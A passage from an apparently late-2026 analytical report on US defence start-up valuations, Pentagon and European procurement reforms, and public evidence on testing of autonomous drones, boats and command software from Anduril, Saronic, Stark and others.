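
Anduril's record fits this account but does not prove it. The Army announced a contract worth up to $20 billion in March 2026, and the company's valuation doubled to $61 billion in May. But by 22 March, nine days after the announcement, Mathews had written that Anduril was reportedly seeking a valuation of about $60 billion, so investors had probably been discussing a price near that before the contract became public. Funding may also help companies win contracts, since officials have reason to prefer a well-funded supplier.

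### Evidence that early awards attract investors

The best causal evidence comes from much smaller contracts. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studies a US Air Force programme that pays small companies to do research. In its "Conventional" competitions, the Air Force names a specific technology it wants, such as a durable conductive coating for aircraft. In "Open" competitions, which began in 2018, companies propose any technology they think the Air Force could use. A first Open award pays about $50,000 for three months of work, and a first Conventional award pays about $150,000 for nine months.

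The researchers compared companies that barely won an award with companies that barely lost, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. Comparing all winners with all losers would prove little, because stronger companies win more awards and would attract more investors anyway. Three evaluators score each application independently, and the Air Force funds the applications with the highest total scores until the money for that competition runs out. Companies just above and just below the cutoff are probably very similar, so any later gap between them likely comes from the award. The main sample held 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award, and the researchers tracked them until January 2023.

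Winning an Open award raised a company's chance of later receiving venture capital by about 12 percentage points, a large effect given that only 9.2% of the whole sample received any. It also raised the chance of a later Pentagon contract outside the small-business programme by about 11 points, against an average of 16.6%. Conventional awards were three times as large but had no positive effect on either outcome. Their winners were more likely to win further small-business research awards, but that result was statistically weak.

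The money itself probably explains little of the effect. When the Air Force raised the award to $75,000 in one Open competition, the researchers found no meaningful difference in results. They think winners can show investors that a large military customer wants their product, much as investors' estimates changed in the drone maker example. They give Anduril as one case, reporting that its first US government contract was an Open award in 2019 and that it had won at least $756 million in contracts from the Navy, the Air Force and Special Operations Command by the end of 2023.

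The estimated gap between the effects of Open and Conventional awards on venture funding is imprecise, and could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 24 points. A larger sample of 21,365 proposals going back to 2003 gave a similar estimate, 11 points, with much less uncertainty. Among 507 companies that had applied to both kinds of competition, the effect on venture funding was positive but no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for age, size and technology. Jason Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Sabrina Howell did the research as an unpaid Pentagon adviser, though the data include losing applicants, whom a promotional study might have left out.

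Howell and colleagues therefore give good evidence that an early award can bring in investors, at least if the company chose what to propose. Conventional awards did not have this effect, which suggests that government money alone does not attract investors. The researchers did not test whether investors pay the right price, and a $50,000 award is very different from a production contract worth billions.

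### Why headline contracts mislead

News reports usually give a contract's ceiling, the most the government can pay under it. The obligation, the amount the government has committed so far, is often much smaller. Agencies have sensible reasons to set high ceilings. The counter-drone awards, for example, are "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" contracts, which let the military place orders as needs arise without negotiating a new contract each time. But the government may never spend most of the ceiling.

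| Contract | Ceiling | Ordered or committed | Share of ceiling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army contract for Anduril's commercial products, March 2026 | $20 billion | $87 million (first order) | 0.4% | Mathews |
| Ten counter-drone contracts, September 2026 | $4.15 billion | $50 million | 1.2% | Lawrence |
| Army command system, October 2026 | $1.8 billion | $162.8 million (base period) | 9% | McMiler |
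| Anduril's ALTIUS-600 drone, October 2025 | $50 million | $1.7 million | 3% | HigherGov |
| Air Force prototypes using Lattice | $99 million | About $43 million | 43% | HigherGov |

The amounts in the third column represent different kinds of commitment. The $162.8 million covers the first stretch of work on the command system, and the other $1.6 billion or so consists of options that the Army may choose not to use. The last two rows come from undated records in HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, and may not include recent orders.

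Anduril would have received some of the orders under its $20 billion Army contract anyway, because the contract replaced more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements (U.S. Army, 2026). HigherGov's record lists it as a ten-year contract that the Army awarded without competition. If the Army spent the whole $20 billion evenly over those ten years, Anduril would receive $2 billion a year, slightly less than its total revenue in 2025.

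Ceilings are not meaningless, as the prototype contract in the last row shows. The government sometimes raises them. The Department of War's *Contracts for May 5, 2026* (2026) records that the ceiling of an Anduril contract for networking space surveillance sensors rose from $99.7 million to $200 million. A high ceiling also lets officials buy quickly once they have the money. Still, investors who treat a ceiling as future revenue could overvalue a company many times over.

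Castelion shows how far a valuation can exceed a company's orders. Investors valued it at $13 billion in August 2026, when the Navy had ordered 50 pre-production prototypes. The company says it has booked more than $500 million in US military contracts over 18 months, which would make its valuation about 26 times its total bookings. It will earn that revenue only as it does the work. Its "$1 billion" funding round consisted of $800 million for shares and a $250 million credit line, and it must repay anything it borrows.

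Anduril and its investors have discussed tying the company's valuation more closely to results. In July 2026, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anduril might raise money at a valuation of roughly $100 billion. One idea was for investors to commit in advance to a second round at a higher valuation, perhaps within a year, at a price that might depend on Anduril meeting financial benchmarks. Reuters did not learn the benchmarks or how much Anduril wanted to raise, and the company said it had made no decisions about future financing.

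Such a deal would protect investors from paying the higher price if growth disappointed. If the benchmarks were for revenue, Anduril would need customers to place orders and pay, so a high contract ceiling would not be enough. Managers would also have a reason to bring sales forward. A deadline for meeting the benchmarks could make a long testing programme, or a dispute over how much human control a weapon needs, more expensive. This is an inference from the reported terms, and nobody has shown that the talks changed what Anduril built or sold.

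### Are defence valuations a bubble?

In a bubble, people buy at prices that a company's future profits could not justify, because they expect to resell at a higher price. Critics can make a strong case that Anduril is in one by comparing its valuation with its contracts. The $20 billion Army contract would bring in at most $2 billion a year over ten years, and the command system $360 million a year. The Air Force wants about 1,000 drone wingmen. If each cost $25 million (an assumed price) and Anduril built half of them over ten years, they would bring in $1.25 billion a year. The total is about $3.6 billion a year if the government buys everything. An investor who bought at $61 billion needs more than five times that revenue, even at the generous software multiple.

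Defenders of the price can answer that these three programmes are only part of Anduril's business. The sum leaves out foreign customers, unreleased products, and most of its work for the Navy, including a shipyard contract worth up to $2.9 billion announced in October. The $18.6 billion in sales that the software multiple requires is under 2% of the American military budget for 2026. Anduril also competes for money that now goes to much larger companies, and it has already beaten Lockheed in one direct contest. This is a reasonable defence of the $61 billion price if Anduril earns profits like a software company's. If buyers instead value it like Lockheed, it would need sales worth about 9% of that budget, which is much harder to believe.

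The doubts are stronger for the industry as a whole. Anduril, Helsing, Castelion, Shield AI and Saronic had combined valuations of about $143 billion at their latest rounds, more than Lockheed was worth in July. Some of them could succeed together, since Saronic's boats do not compete with Castelion's missiles. But Anduril, Helsing and Shield AI all sell drones and the software to fly them, and their investors cannot all be right about who will dominate. Investors who bought shares early at low prices can absorb many failures, because one success may return 50 times their money, but those who need Anduril to triple in value from $61 billion can absorb far fewer.

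Congress did not pass a budget for the year that began in October 2026. It extended the previous year's spending levels until mid-December, and most of the orders under the ten counter-drone contracts will depend on what it does next. Javaheri sees the longer trend as favourable because he thinks money for autonomy and counter-drone weapons is moving from experimental budgets into more durable forms of purchasing, as investors have been waiting for it to do. He may well be right about the trend, but even a delay would hurt a company whose valuation requires 50% growth every year.

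Those who reject the idea of a bubble also point out that these companies have real products and customers, unlike many businesses in past manias. Experienced investors have also bought in. JPMorganChase and funds managed by Carlyle co-led Castelion's round with Andreessen Horowitz, and T. Rowe Price, which mostly invests in listed companies, also invested.

However, a good company can still be a bad investment. Suppose Anduril increases its revenue ninefold, to $20 billion in 2030, and buyers then value it at three times sales. It would be worth $60 billion, and investors who paid the May 2026 price would have made nothing. Famous investors are not very reassuring either, because popular start-ups can now set the terms. Before SpaceX went public in June 2026, it limited the financial information it gave investors in its private rounds, according to Jeans and Wang.

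If valuations fell sharply, the factories that investors had paid for would still exist, and the Pentagon might be able to buy weapons from them without having paid the full cost of their construction. But Mathews warns that heavy losses on fixed-price work could weaken Anduril's finances and harm the Army formations that rely on its products. The Army might then have to pay more to keep its supplier in business, which would return to the government some of the risk that Steckman wants industry to carry.

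## How have governments changed the rules to buy faster?

Since 2025 the Pentagon has rewritten many of the rules that affect how long weapons companies wait for orders. Most of the changes loosen or bypass the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the standard rules for federal purchases. Under the regulation, officials normally have to let every qualified company compete, and they must publish what they plan to buy and record what they bought. If a product has no commercial market to test its price, the seller usually has to show officials what the work costs. A company that thinks it lost unfairly can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, and a protest usually halts work for up to 100 days.

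These protections take time, and they burden new companies more than established ones. Lockheed Martin has long had accounting systems that satisfy the government, while a start-up has to build them. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) describes two Army programmes in which newcomers struggled with the cost rules when the Army moved to an ordinary contract. One programme lost two to three months. In the other, the prime contractor bought the newcomer and tracked its costs itself.

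### Other transaction agreements and commercial solutions openings

The Federal Acquisition Regulation does not apply to other transaction agreements, so officials and the company negotiate every term, including what the company must disclose. Congress first let DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, use these agreements in 1989, then extended the authority to the whole department. The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through them in the 2016 fiscal year and more than $18 billion in 2024.

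About 90% of the money from 2021 to 2024 paid for prototypes, but investors care more about what comes after. If a company won its agreement in a competition and the prototype succeeded, the Pentagon may give it the production order without holding another competition. Congress allowed this in its defence act for 2015, according to *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), a paper from MITRE, a non-profit that advises the government. This rule helps explain why a small prototype award can add so much to a company's valuation.

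Several safeguards apply only if officials negotiate them into the agreement. The company need not follow federal cost accounting standards, and some agreements let it withdraw without the government's consent, which an ordinary contractor generally can't do. GAO hears protests about these agreements only on narrow grounds, mainly whether the agency had the right to use one.

Some limits remain. A prototype agreement must meet at least one of four legal conditions:

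- A "nontraditional" contractor or a non-profit research institution takes part.
- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Industry shares the cost.
- A senior official approves the deal because of exceptional circumstances.

The agreement must also involve research or a prototype. A bill called the FoRGED Act proposed letting the Pentagon go straight to production, but in March 2026 MITRE still described the requirement as in force.

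"Nontraditional" companies include more than start-ups. The only two among the ten largest recipients from 2021 to 2024 were Microsoft and AstraZeneca. Lockheed received $3.1 billion over the same period and Northrop Grumman $2.7 billion.

A commercial solutions opening is a way of choosing a company, and the deal that follows is often an other transaction agreement. The Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon set up in 2015 to buy from commercial technology firms, uses these openings as its standard method. Officials publish a short description of a problem instead of a detailed requirement. Companies reply with a brief pitch, the most promising ones present their ideas, and officials negotiate with those they like best. Any company may reply, so the process is still competitive. But because officials are comparing different ideas for solving a problem instead of bids on the same specification,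 unfair treatment is harder to prove.

These routes can save months, but the savings vary. One official told GAO that companies took three to six months to answer a request for proposals under ordinary rules, and one to two months under an other transaction agreement. The Space Force cut two to three months from a selection expected to take five, partly by hearing presentations in person. Among the programmes GAO studied, awarding an agreement took anywhere from about one month to 16. In its own guide, the Pentagon calls it a myth that the agreements are always faster, because negotiating every term can take longer than accepting standard ones.

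### Urgent purchases and enterprise agreements

The ordinary rules also let officials skip competition if they explain in writing why only one company can meet the need or why they cannot wait. In September 2026 the Marine Corps bought $15.7 million of Anduril's Pulsar-L drone jammers for its amphibious vehicles without competition. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Marine Corps awards Anduril nearly $16M for Pulsar-Lite EW system* that the Marine Corps' stated reason was that nothing else met the need within the vehicle's limits on space, weight and power.

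The Marines still made this purchase public, announcing their intention months before and publishing the award, so rivals had a chance to object. But they did not say how many jammers they were buying, so outsiders cannot work out the price of each one. The purchase was also not especially quick for an "urgent" need, with deliveries due to start in January 2027.

An enterprise agreement is like a price list that the two sides agree on in advance. Matthew Steckman, Anduril's president, called the Army's agreement with his company "an ordering guide" open to any federal buyer (DefenseScoop, 2026) and said "There's no money attached to it" (DroneXL, 2026). The U.S. Army expects the agreed prices to save weeks of negotiation on each purchase. The first order came within about a week of the announcement.

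The Army's agreement with Anduril removes the safeguard of competition for each order. The Army awarded the agreement itself without competition, and a rival can generally challenge an order under such a contract only by arguing that it falls outside the contract's scope. The Army has promised that the agreement will not replace competition on future programmes, but that promise gives an officer who needs counter-drone software no reason to run a contest that takes months when they can order from the list within days.

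The government probably loses access to cost data too. Federal cost accounting standards apply to noncommercial contracts, and the Army describes Anduril's products as commercially available. Buyers usually trust a commercial price because many other customers have already paid it. That reasoning is much weaker for weapons than for laptops, because almost all weapons buyers are governments. Volume discounts and the end of middlemen's fees may still make the Anduril deal cheaper than the purchases it replaced, but officials would need to know the company's costs to judge whether the prices are good.

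The Army based its agreement with Anduril on one it signed with the data company Palantir in July 2025, which has a $10 billion ceiling (Nextgov's *Army, Anduril enter into new $20B enterprise agreement* (2026)). The Palantir agreement merged 15 main contracts and 60 related ones, according to the U.S. Army (2025). The Army told Breaking Defense (2026) that by March 2026, 14 enterprise contracts had replaced 118 separate ones, a cut of 88%. By the Army's other counts, the Palantir and Anduril agreements alone replaced more than 118 contracts, so it must be counting in more than one way. The 88% figure also measures only the reduction in contracts, not the quality of the suppliers.

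### How the Air Force bought its drone wingmen

The Air Force's drone wingmen, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, show that governments can sometimes buy quickly and still hold a competition. The service announced the idea in early 2022. In April 2024 it chose Anduril and General Atomics from five bidders to build and test prototypes. Trevithick (2026) reports in *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production* that General Atomics' aircraft first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's in October. The Air Force awarded the production contracts on 17 June 2026, about 26 months after the prototype awards and four months ahead of schedule.

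The Air Force invited all five original bidders, including Boeing, Lockheed and Northrop, to compete again when it could have extended the prototype contracts. It picked the same two companies, General Atomics and Anduril (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*). They had some advantage, having spent two years designing, building and testing prototypes at the government's expense. But the other three had a formal chance to offer something better, and the programme still finished early.

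Under the usual process, the Air Force would have fixed its full requirements before asking for designs, and would probably have finished developing one aircraft before ordering it in large numbers. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's costliest programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The wingmen will be much faster if the schedule holds. They should enter service towards the end of the decade, about seven years after the Air Force announced the idea and five after it awarded the prototype contracts.

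The time saved comes mostly from overlapping steps that the ordinary route takes one at a time. Anduril worked on its production methods for two years while it was still developing its aircraft. The known danger of overlap is that the government may order many copies of a design before tests find its faults. One of General Atomics' aircraft crashed shortly after takeoff in April 2026. Test flights stopped for about six weeks and resumed with a software fix, and the production order followed within weeks. The official in charge said the crash had not affected the decision to buy from two companies. Having two designs does limit the damage if one proves bad.

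The U.S. Air Force is buying the software that flies the aircraft separately from the aircraft themselves. It chose a pool of six companies and funded Anduril, Shield AI and RTX's Collins Aerospace for the first of two six-month contests. The winner will receive its full licence fee only if pilots and other users judge that its software meets their needs. All six companies must follow a technical standard that the government owns, so that any company's software should run on any company's aircraft. The standard matters more because Anduril is the only firm with contracts for both the aircraft and the software.

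Public reporting fared worse, as the price of each aircraft is secret. Officials say only that it meets their goal of a third of an F-35's price, or under about $30 million. At that price, the roughly 150 planned for this decade would cost up to $4.5 billion. The Air Force asked for nearly $1 billion for 2027 to begin buying them. But the temporary extension of last year's spending normally bars new purchases, so a contract the Air Force signed four months early may still have to wait for the money.

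### What the United States changed, and what is only planned

The Air Force made its choices under both older and new rules. The changes since 2025 push the whole Pentagon to buy faster too.

| When | Change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth makes other transaction agreements the default for software | In force |
| April 2025 | President Trump's executive order gives such agreements preference and demands plans for wider reform | In force |
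| November 2025 | Hegseth issues an overhaul of the purchasing system | Partly carried out |
| Late 2025 | Congress requires faster delivery and more commercial buying in its defence act for 2026 | Law, with the Pentagon still carrying it out in July 2026 |
| June 2026 | Hegseth creates a single manager for uncrewed systems | Post created, organisation still forming |
| September and November 2026 | Hegseth's counter-drone memos treat delay as a risk | In force, though some new procedures have to be built first |
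| September 2026 | Hegseth proposes an Autonomous Warfare Command | Planned |

Some orders were slow to change behaviour. GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* found mixed results from the push to make these two purchasing routes the default. Actions under other transaction agreements, which include both new agreements and changes to existing ones, rose about 12%, from 1,849 in the first three months of 2025 to 2,069 in the next three.

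The November 2025 overhaul is the broadest change. Until now the Pentagon has managed each weapon as a separate programme, with its own money and schedule. The new strategy groups related weapons into portfolios, so that a manager can consider several products for the same need. It also aims to replace the formal study that compares alternatives before a programme begins, and to tailor test plans to a programme's size and type. GAO welcomed parts of this approach but noted that the Pentagon had struggled to carry out earlier reforms with the same aim.

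Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had issued a memo creating a dedicated manager for both offensive and defensive uncrewed systems. The manager answers directly to the department's leadership.

The counter-drone memos affect daily decisions more directly. The first, dated 28 September 2026, dealt with slow approvals for radio frequencies, weapon safety and software. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that it calls for one department-wide process to clear software for military networks, which should take days or weeks instead of months for systems that have already passed testing.

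A corrected version, dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or refusal of a counter-drone request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. Hegseth wrote that the department would not let "self-imposed restrictions" hold up its defences against drones. The rule addresses a real imbalance, since officials who delay a weapon rarely answer for the soldiers it might have protected. But it may create the opposite imbalance, because officials must now report refusals, while published accounts of the memo mention no similar requirement for those who approve too readily.

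Legal reviews still end up with the Pentagon's general counsel, but the corrected counter-drone guidance changed who handles them along the way. It dropped a deputy general counsel whom the September version had assigned to the work, along with a line giving that lawyer a role in reviews before fielding. It also withdrew a statement that the task force belonged to the new manager's organisation (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Five months after Hegseth created the manager's post, the department had not settled in writing where the task force fits.

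The largest change would be the Autonomous Warfare Command, which does not yet exist. Hegseth announced on 30 September that he wanted a four-star headquarters to bring together the services' scattered drone efforts. It would have "service-like authorities", meaning powers to buy and train that normally belong to the Army, Navy or Air Force. Special Operations Command already has some of these powers. Owen West took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit to lead the planning team.

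West's team set deadlines for the command in a 30 November memo, which Vincent obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Guidance to the armed forces was due by 4 December 2026. The team must consult Congress on the command's purchasing powers by 31 December and choose a commander for the president to nominate by 7 January 2027. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the memo suggests that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. That would presumably give the command a weaker legal basis and make it easier for a successor to undo.

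The command would replace several customers with one. A drone maker that the Army turns down today can still try the Navy or the Marines. If one headquarters made most of the choices, an early win or a rejection would matter more to a company and its investors.

### How Europe and Ukraine buy

European governments have relaxed different safeguards. Britain has mainly set itself deadlines. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for contracts within two years for major platforms, one year for upgrades and three months for commercial products. It also reserved at least a tenth of the equipment budget for novel technology. These deadlines put pressure on officials but give them no new legal powers, and officials can miss them without attracting much attention.

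The budget committee of Germany's parliament has long had to approve every military contract worth more than €25 million, so politicians can question a drone purchase before the ministry signs. The US Congress votes money for programmes and rarely gets that chance with a single contract. Germany tried to speed up other parts of the buying process with a 2022 law, which let military buyers stop dividing large orders into lots for smaller firms. The law also required review bodies to give weight to defence needs when a losing bidder challenges an award.

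The European Union lends its members money for weapons and leaves the buying to them. To use its €150 billion loan fund, at least two countries generally have to buy together, though governments that wanted to move quickly could buy alone until the end of May 2026. Joint orders are larger, which suits companies that need volume, but the governments have to agree on one design first. At least 65% of a weapon's components, by cost, must come from Europe, including Ukraine, which makes it harder for an American company to sell through the fund unless it manufactures in Europe.

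Ukraine has moved furthest from central buying, since front-line units choose and buy many of the drones they fly. A unit that dislikes a drone can order another model the next month, so suppliers keep competing after a sale, whereas in the American system competition largely ends when officials award the contract. Small orders also limit the losses from a bad choice.

The same arrangement is hard to oversee because a central office will struggle to track what so many buyers paid. Having many buyers also makes it harder to standardize spare parts and training across an army. Ukraine's soldiers accept these drawbacks because they are fighting a war at home. A peacetime army would lose the safeguard of an audit and have no battlefield results to judge its purchases by.

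### The case for speed

People who want faster buying point first to how quickly drone warfare changes. In Ukraine both sides alter their drones and jammers at least yearly, so a weapon that takes a decade to arrive may face defences no one imagined when officials wrote the requirement. "Small unmanned systems are the defining threat of our time," Hegseth wrote in the November memo. In this view, the ordinary safeguards protect taxpayers from a bad price but do nothing for soldiers whose weapons arrive late. Steven Simoni of Allen Control Systems told Mathews that the old system rewarded "presentations, prototypes, and promises". Slow buying also favours the prime contractors, which can afford to wait.

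GAO agrees with much of the diagnosis. In its 2026 assessment, it attributes some of the delay to overly prescriptive requirements. It also warns that the 12-year average will probably rise, because several programmes have postponed important steps without changing their delivery dates. That average exaggerates the gap, since it comes from the most expensive programmes, such as submarines and nuclear missiles, which nobody expects to redesign every year.

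A more serious objection is that contracts cause only a small part of the delay. The two or three months that faster selection might save are about 2% of 12 years. GAO is more concerned about programmes that begin before their technology is ready. The Pentagon also has a fast route for development, the middle tier of acquisition, which is meant to deliver within five years. Of 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology. GAO examined eight programmes on the route in 2026 and found that seven still had technology that needed more work.

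Two Army projects illustrate the problem. In 2019 the Army used an other transaction agreement to develop a longer-range howitzer. The howitzer's new gun and turret could not withstand repeated firing, and the Army cancelled the project in 2023. GAO blamed the technology, not the type of contract. The Army also gave Microsoft a ten-year agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, and had committed about $1.4 billion by April 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) found that the headset programme had delivered no operational capability after three purchasing efforts in eight years.

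Defenders of the new companies can reply that Anduril's model addresses this weakness, because the company develops a product before it asks the Pentagon to buy. That is a fair point when the product is finished. Officials similarly told GAO that a production agreement outside the ordinary rules suits existing commercial products better than complex new weapons. So the fast routes probably work best for small drones, jammers and software that already perform well, and worst for new weapons that have not yet been shown to work.

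### The case against, and what the auditors found

Critics of the fast routes worry about dependence on one supplier, overpaying and weak records. The dependence comes from the same features that save time. When a production order needs no second competition, it goes to whoever won the first, perhaps years earlier, even if rivals have since improved. In the two programmes GAO studied that planned to move into production this way, officials said avoiding a new competition was the main benefit.

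The evidence on price is thinner, because auditors would need the missing cost data to measure overpayment. One official who had run a production agreement believed that the government would have got a better deal under the ordinary rules. Other officials' decisions are stronger evidence. Of 18 weapon programmes in GAO's sample that began with other transaction agreements, ten had returned to ordinary contracts for production or planned to. Some Army officials wanted to stay outside the ordinary rules, but their leaders told them the programmes were too expensive for that. The sample covered air defence, long-range missiles and artillery, and satellites, so it offers little direct evidence about drone start-ups. Fixed prices partly address the risk of overpayment, because the company pays for cost overruns, but they don't show whether the price was too high to begin with.

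In 2024 the Pentagon committed more than $16 billion to prototype agreements and about $2 billion to production agreements. It does not systematically track ordinary production contracts that grow out of prototypes, so it cannot say how many of those prototypes became weapons that reached soldiers. The department counted such contracts by hand for its 2023 report to Congress and listed 48, but GAO found that only seven qualified. Most of the rest were other transaction agreements. Pentagon officials said they had left a field out of the form they sent to staff, and they restored it for the following year.

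It is also hard to tell who gets the money. About half of the prototype spending from 2021 to 2024 went through consortia, groups of companies with a manager that passes on the government's payments. In 2023 and 2024, 16% of the relevant records named the manager instead of the company doing the work. Agreements with a significant nontraditional participant received about $59 billion over the four years, but the Pentagon does not know how much of that reached the nontraditional firms. That is the most important number for judging whether the fast routes have opened the arms market to newcomers.

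The Pentagon agreed in 2025 to fix its tracking of production contracts and consortium members. Congress also told it to set up, by December 2025, a way to count awards to nontraditional companies. Better record-keeping would help, but these agreements also rely on the judgment of the officials who write them, and one part of the department told GAO it had refused some requests for production agreements because it lacked experienced staff. In GAO's 2026 survey, most weapon programmes reported workforce problems, and most said they were not replacing the people who had left.

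## Are the weapons tested well enough before they are used?

Faster buying leaves less time for testing, and the public record does not show whether autonomous weapons are tested enough. Companies and armed forces rarely publish how many trials a weapon went through or how often it failed. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaked accounts of failures, some of them serious. The Pentagon has also cut the staff of the office that independently checks its test results, and wants to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

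### Why these weapons are hard to test

Weapons normally go through two kinds of test. In developmental testing, the maker and the military buyer work together to find faults and check that the design meets its specification. Failures are normal at this stage, and engineers fix them and test again. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions, and testers who work for neither the maker nor the purchasing programme judge the results. Operational testing shows whether a weapon would be useful in combat, as the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight stresses in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. For instance, a drone whose warhead pierces thick armour on a company's range may still miss every tank in combat.

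Testers of a semi-autonomous drone mainly need to check whether it hits the truck the operator marked, but with an autonomous drone they must also check whether it picks the right truck and leaves the others alone. That takes trials with civilian vehicles, wrecks and decoys in the area, and a record of every attack the drone should not have made, because a count of successful hits would miss those errors.

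The number of conditions to test multiplies with each added variable. Suppose a drone has to work over five kinds of terrain, in four kinds of weather and four levels of light, against five kinds of jamming and six types of target. That makes 2,400 combinations, and testing each one ten times would take 24,000 flights. Simulation can cover far more cases at low cost, but only those its programmers thought to include. The enemy also keeps changing its jammers, so even good test results go out of date.

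Detecting rare errors also takes many trials. A weapon that makes an error once in every 100 uses on average has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without one (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Testers need about 300 error-free trials to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below one in a thousand.

Software updates weaken the evidence from earlier trials. A change that helps a drone recognise tanks in snow might make it worse at telling a tank from a tractor. Unless engineers can show that an update did not change the relevant parts of the software, they should repeat many of those trials. Companies that send out new software every few weeks therefore need a way to repeat most tests automatically, but some of the important ones involve flying real drones.

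### Anduril's drones

In autumn 2025 an Air Force plane released an Altius, a winged Anduril drone that can scout or carry a warhead, over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The drone dived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test soon afterwards, according to an Air Force summary reported in Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Anduril called such incidents "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said that Altius drones had flown more than 2,000 hours. Two crashes would be alarming in ten flights but might be acceptable in 200 for a cheap drone, and Reuters could not find out how many Altius flights had failed.

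Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* summarises a reply in which the company gives a better example of its methods. During routine checks, a software fault made an Altius launch tube recoil in a way that worried the team. Engineers paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew the drone two days later. Developmental testing is meant to find such faults, and nobody outside the company needed to worry about this one.

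The problems with Ghost, Anduril's small uncrewed reconnaissance helicopter, are harder to excuse. Anduril sent about 40 to Ukraine early in the war, and Russian jamming frustrated the soldiers who flew them. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans. Anduril replied that everyone had trouble with jamming at first. It also acknowledges that Altius struggled early on, when jamming left many drones with hit rates of only 10% to 15%. After Ukrainian soldiers had found Ghost's weaknesses in combat, the company kept engineers in Ukraine at its own expense and redesigned the aircraft, delivering the new Ghost X in December 2023.

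In January 2025 a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during a US Army exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor problem and fixed it. By Anduril's count, a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division later flew the drone on nearly 400 sorties for more than 200 hours. This is one of the few reported crashes for which outsiders know roughly how much the model has flown. A division spokesman praised the drone's performance but wanted better power management in extreme cold. Anduril also claimed that the brigade "performed 300 percent more effectively" than units without Ghost X, but outsiders can't assess this without knowing how effectiveness was measured.

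Some of Anduril's answers about its testing avoid the question. The Wall Street Journal reported a fire during one of the company's weapons tests. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, replied that it had burned 0.0002% of the test site and that Camp Pendleton, a Marine base, has more than 200 fires a year (TBPN Digest (2025)). The size of the fire is a fair answer to a charge of recklessness, but it does not show whether the weapon worked.

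### Drone boats and the Army's command network

The US Navy had several accidents with drone boats in 2025. Jeans, a Reuters reporter, described a July test off California in which one boat stalled and another hit it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Saronic made one boat and its rival BlackSea Technologies made the other. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention. A person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the outside software that steered them.

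Both companies and the Navy declined to comment. The Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, then paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, an established contractor that supplied some of the control software.

Boats running Anduril's Lattice software failed in another exercise, and military personnel spent the night towing them ashore. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if the software was not corrected at once. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces this part of the Wall Street Journal's account. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril said that engineers fixed the fault before testing resumed, and that large exercises that combine many companies' systems are the right place to find such problems.

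That is a reasonable defence of the software failure, but it does not address the sailors' other complaint, that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. Buyers can tolerate a prototype that breaks down if the maker is frank about its limits. They cannot plan safe tests without knowing those limits.

Anduril and its partners had a prototype of the Army's Next Generation Command and Control system working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract. In a memo of 5 September 2025, an Army technology official wrote that the platform had "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" (Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*) and advised treating it as a "very high risk" (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). An attacker inside such a network might read its data or corrupt the information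 that commanders use to choose targets.

The Army said it had reduced the risks, and Anduril said it had corrected the flaws within weeks. The Army's own check worked, since an official found the problem while the system was still a prototype. But the flaws were basic, which suggests that the developers had put speed ahead of security. Army leaders have since said that cybersecurity shaped the platform from the beginning (Axios, *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026), which is hard to reconcile with the memo. The Army moved the system from prototype to delivery in June 2026 after exercises with two divisions (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). Exercises can show that soldiers can use a network, but finding out whether a skilled attacker could break into it takes a different kind of test.

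### Strike drones from Stark and Helsing

The German start-up Stark had the worst public result. In trials with British and German forces in October 2025, its Virtus strike drone missed its targets in all four attempts, according to DroneXL (2025). Two of those attempts were at Haraka Storm, a British Army exercise in Kenya, where Stark brought four drones but launched only two. *At Haraka Storm, failure is a 'feature, not a bug' for Stark* (Resilience Media) quotes a person at the exercise who said both missed "considerably". One drone's battery caught fire, and another crashed in woodland.

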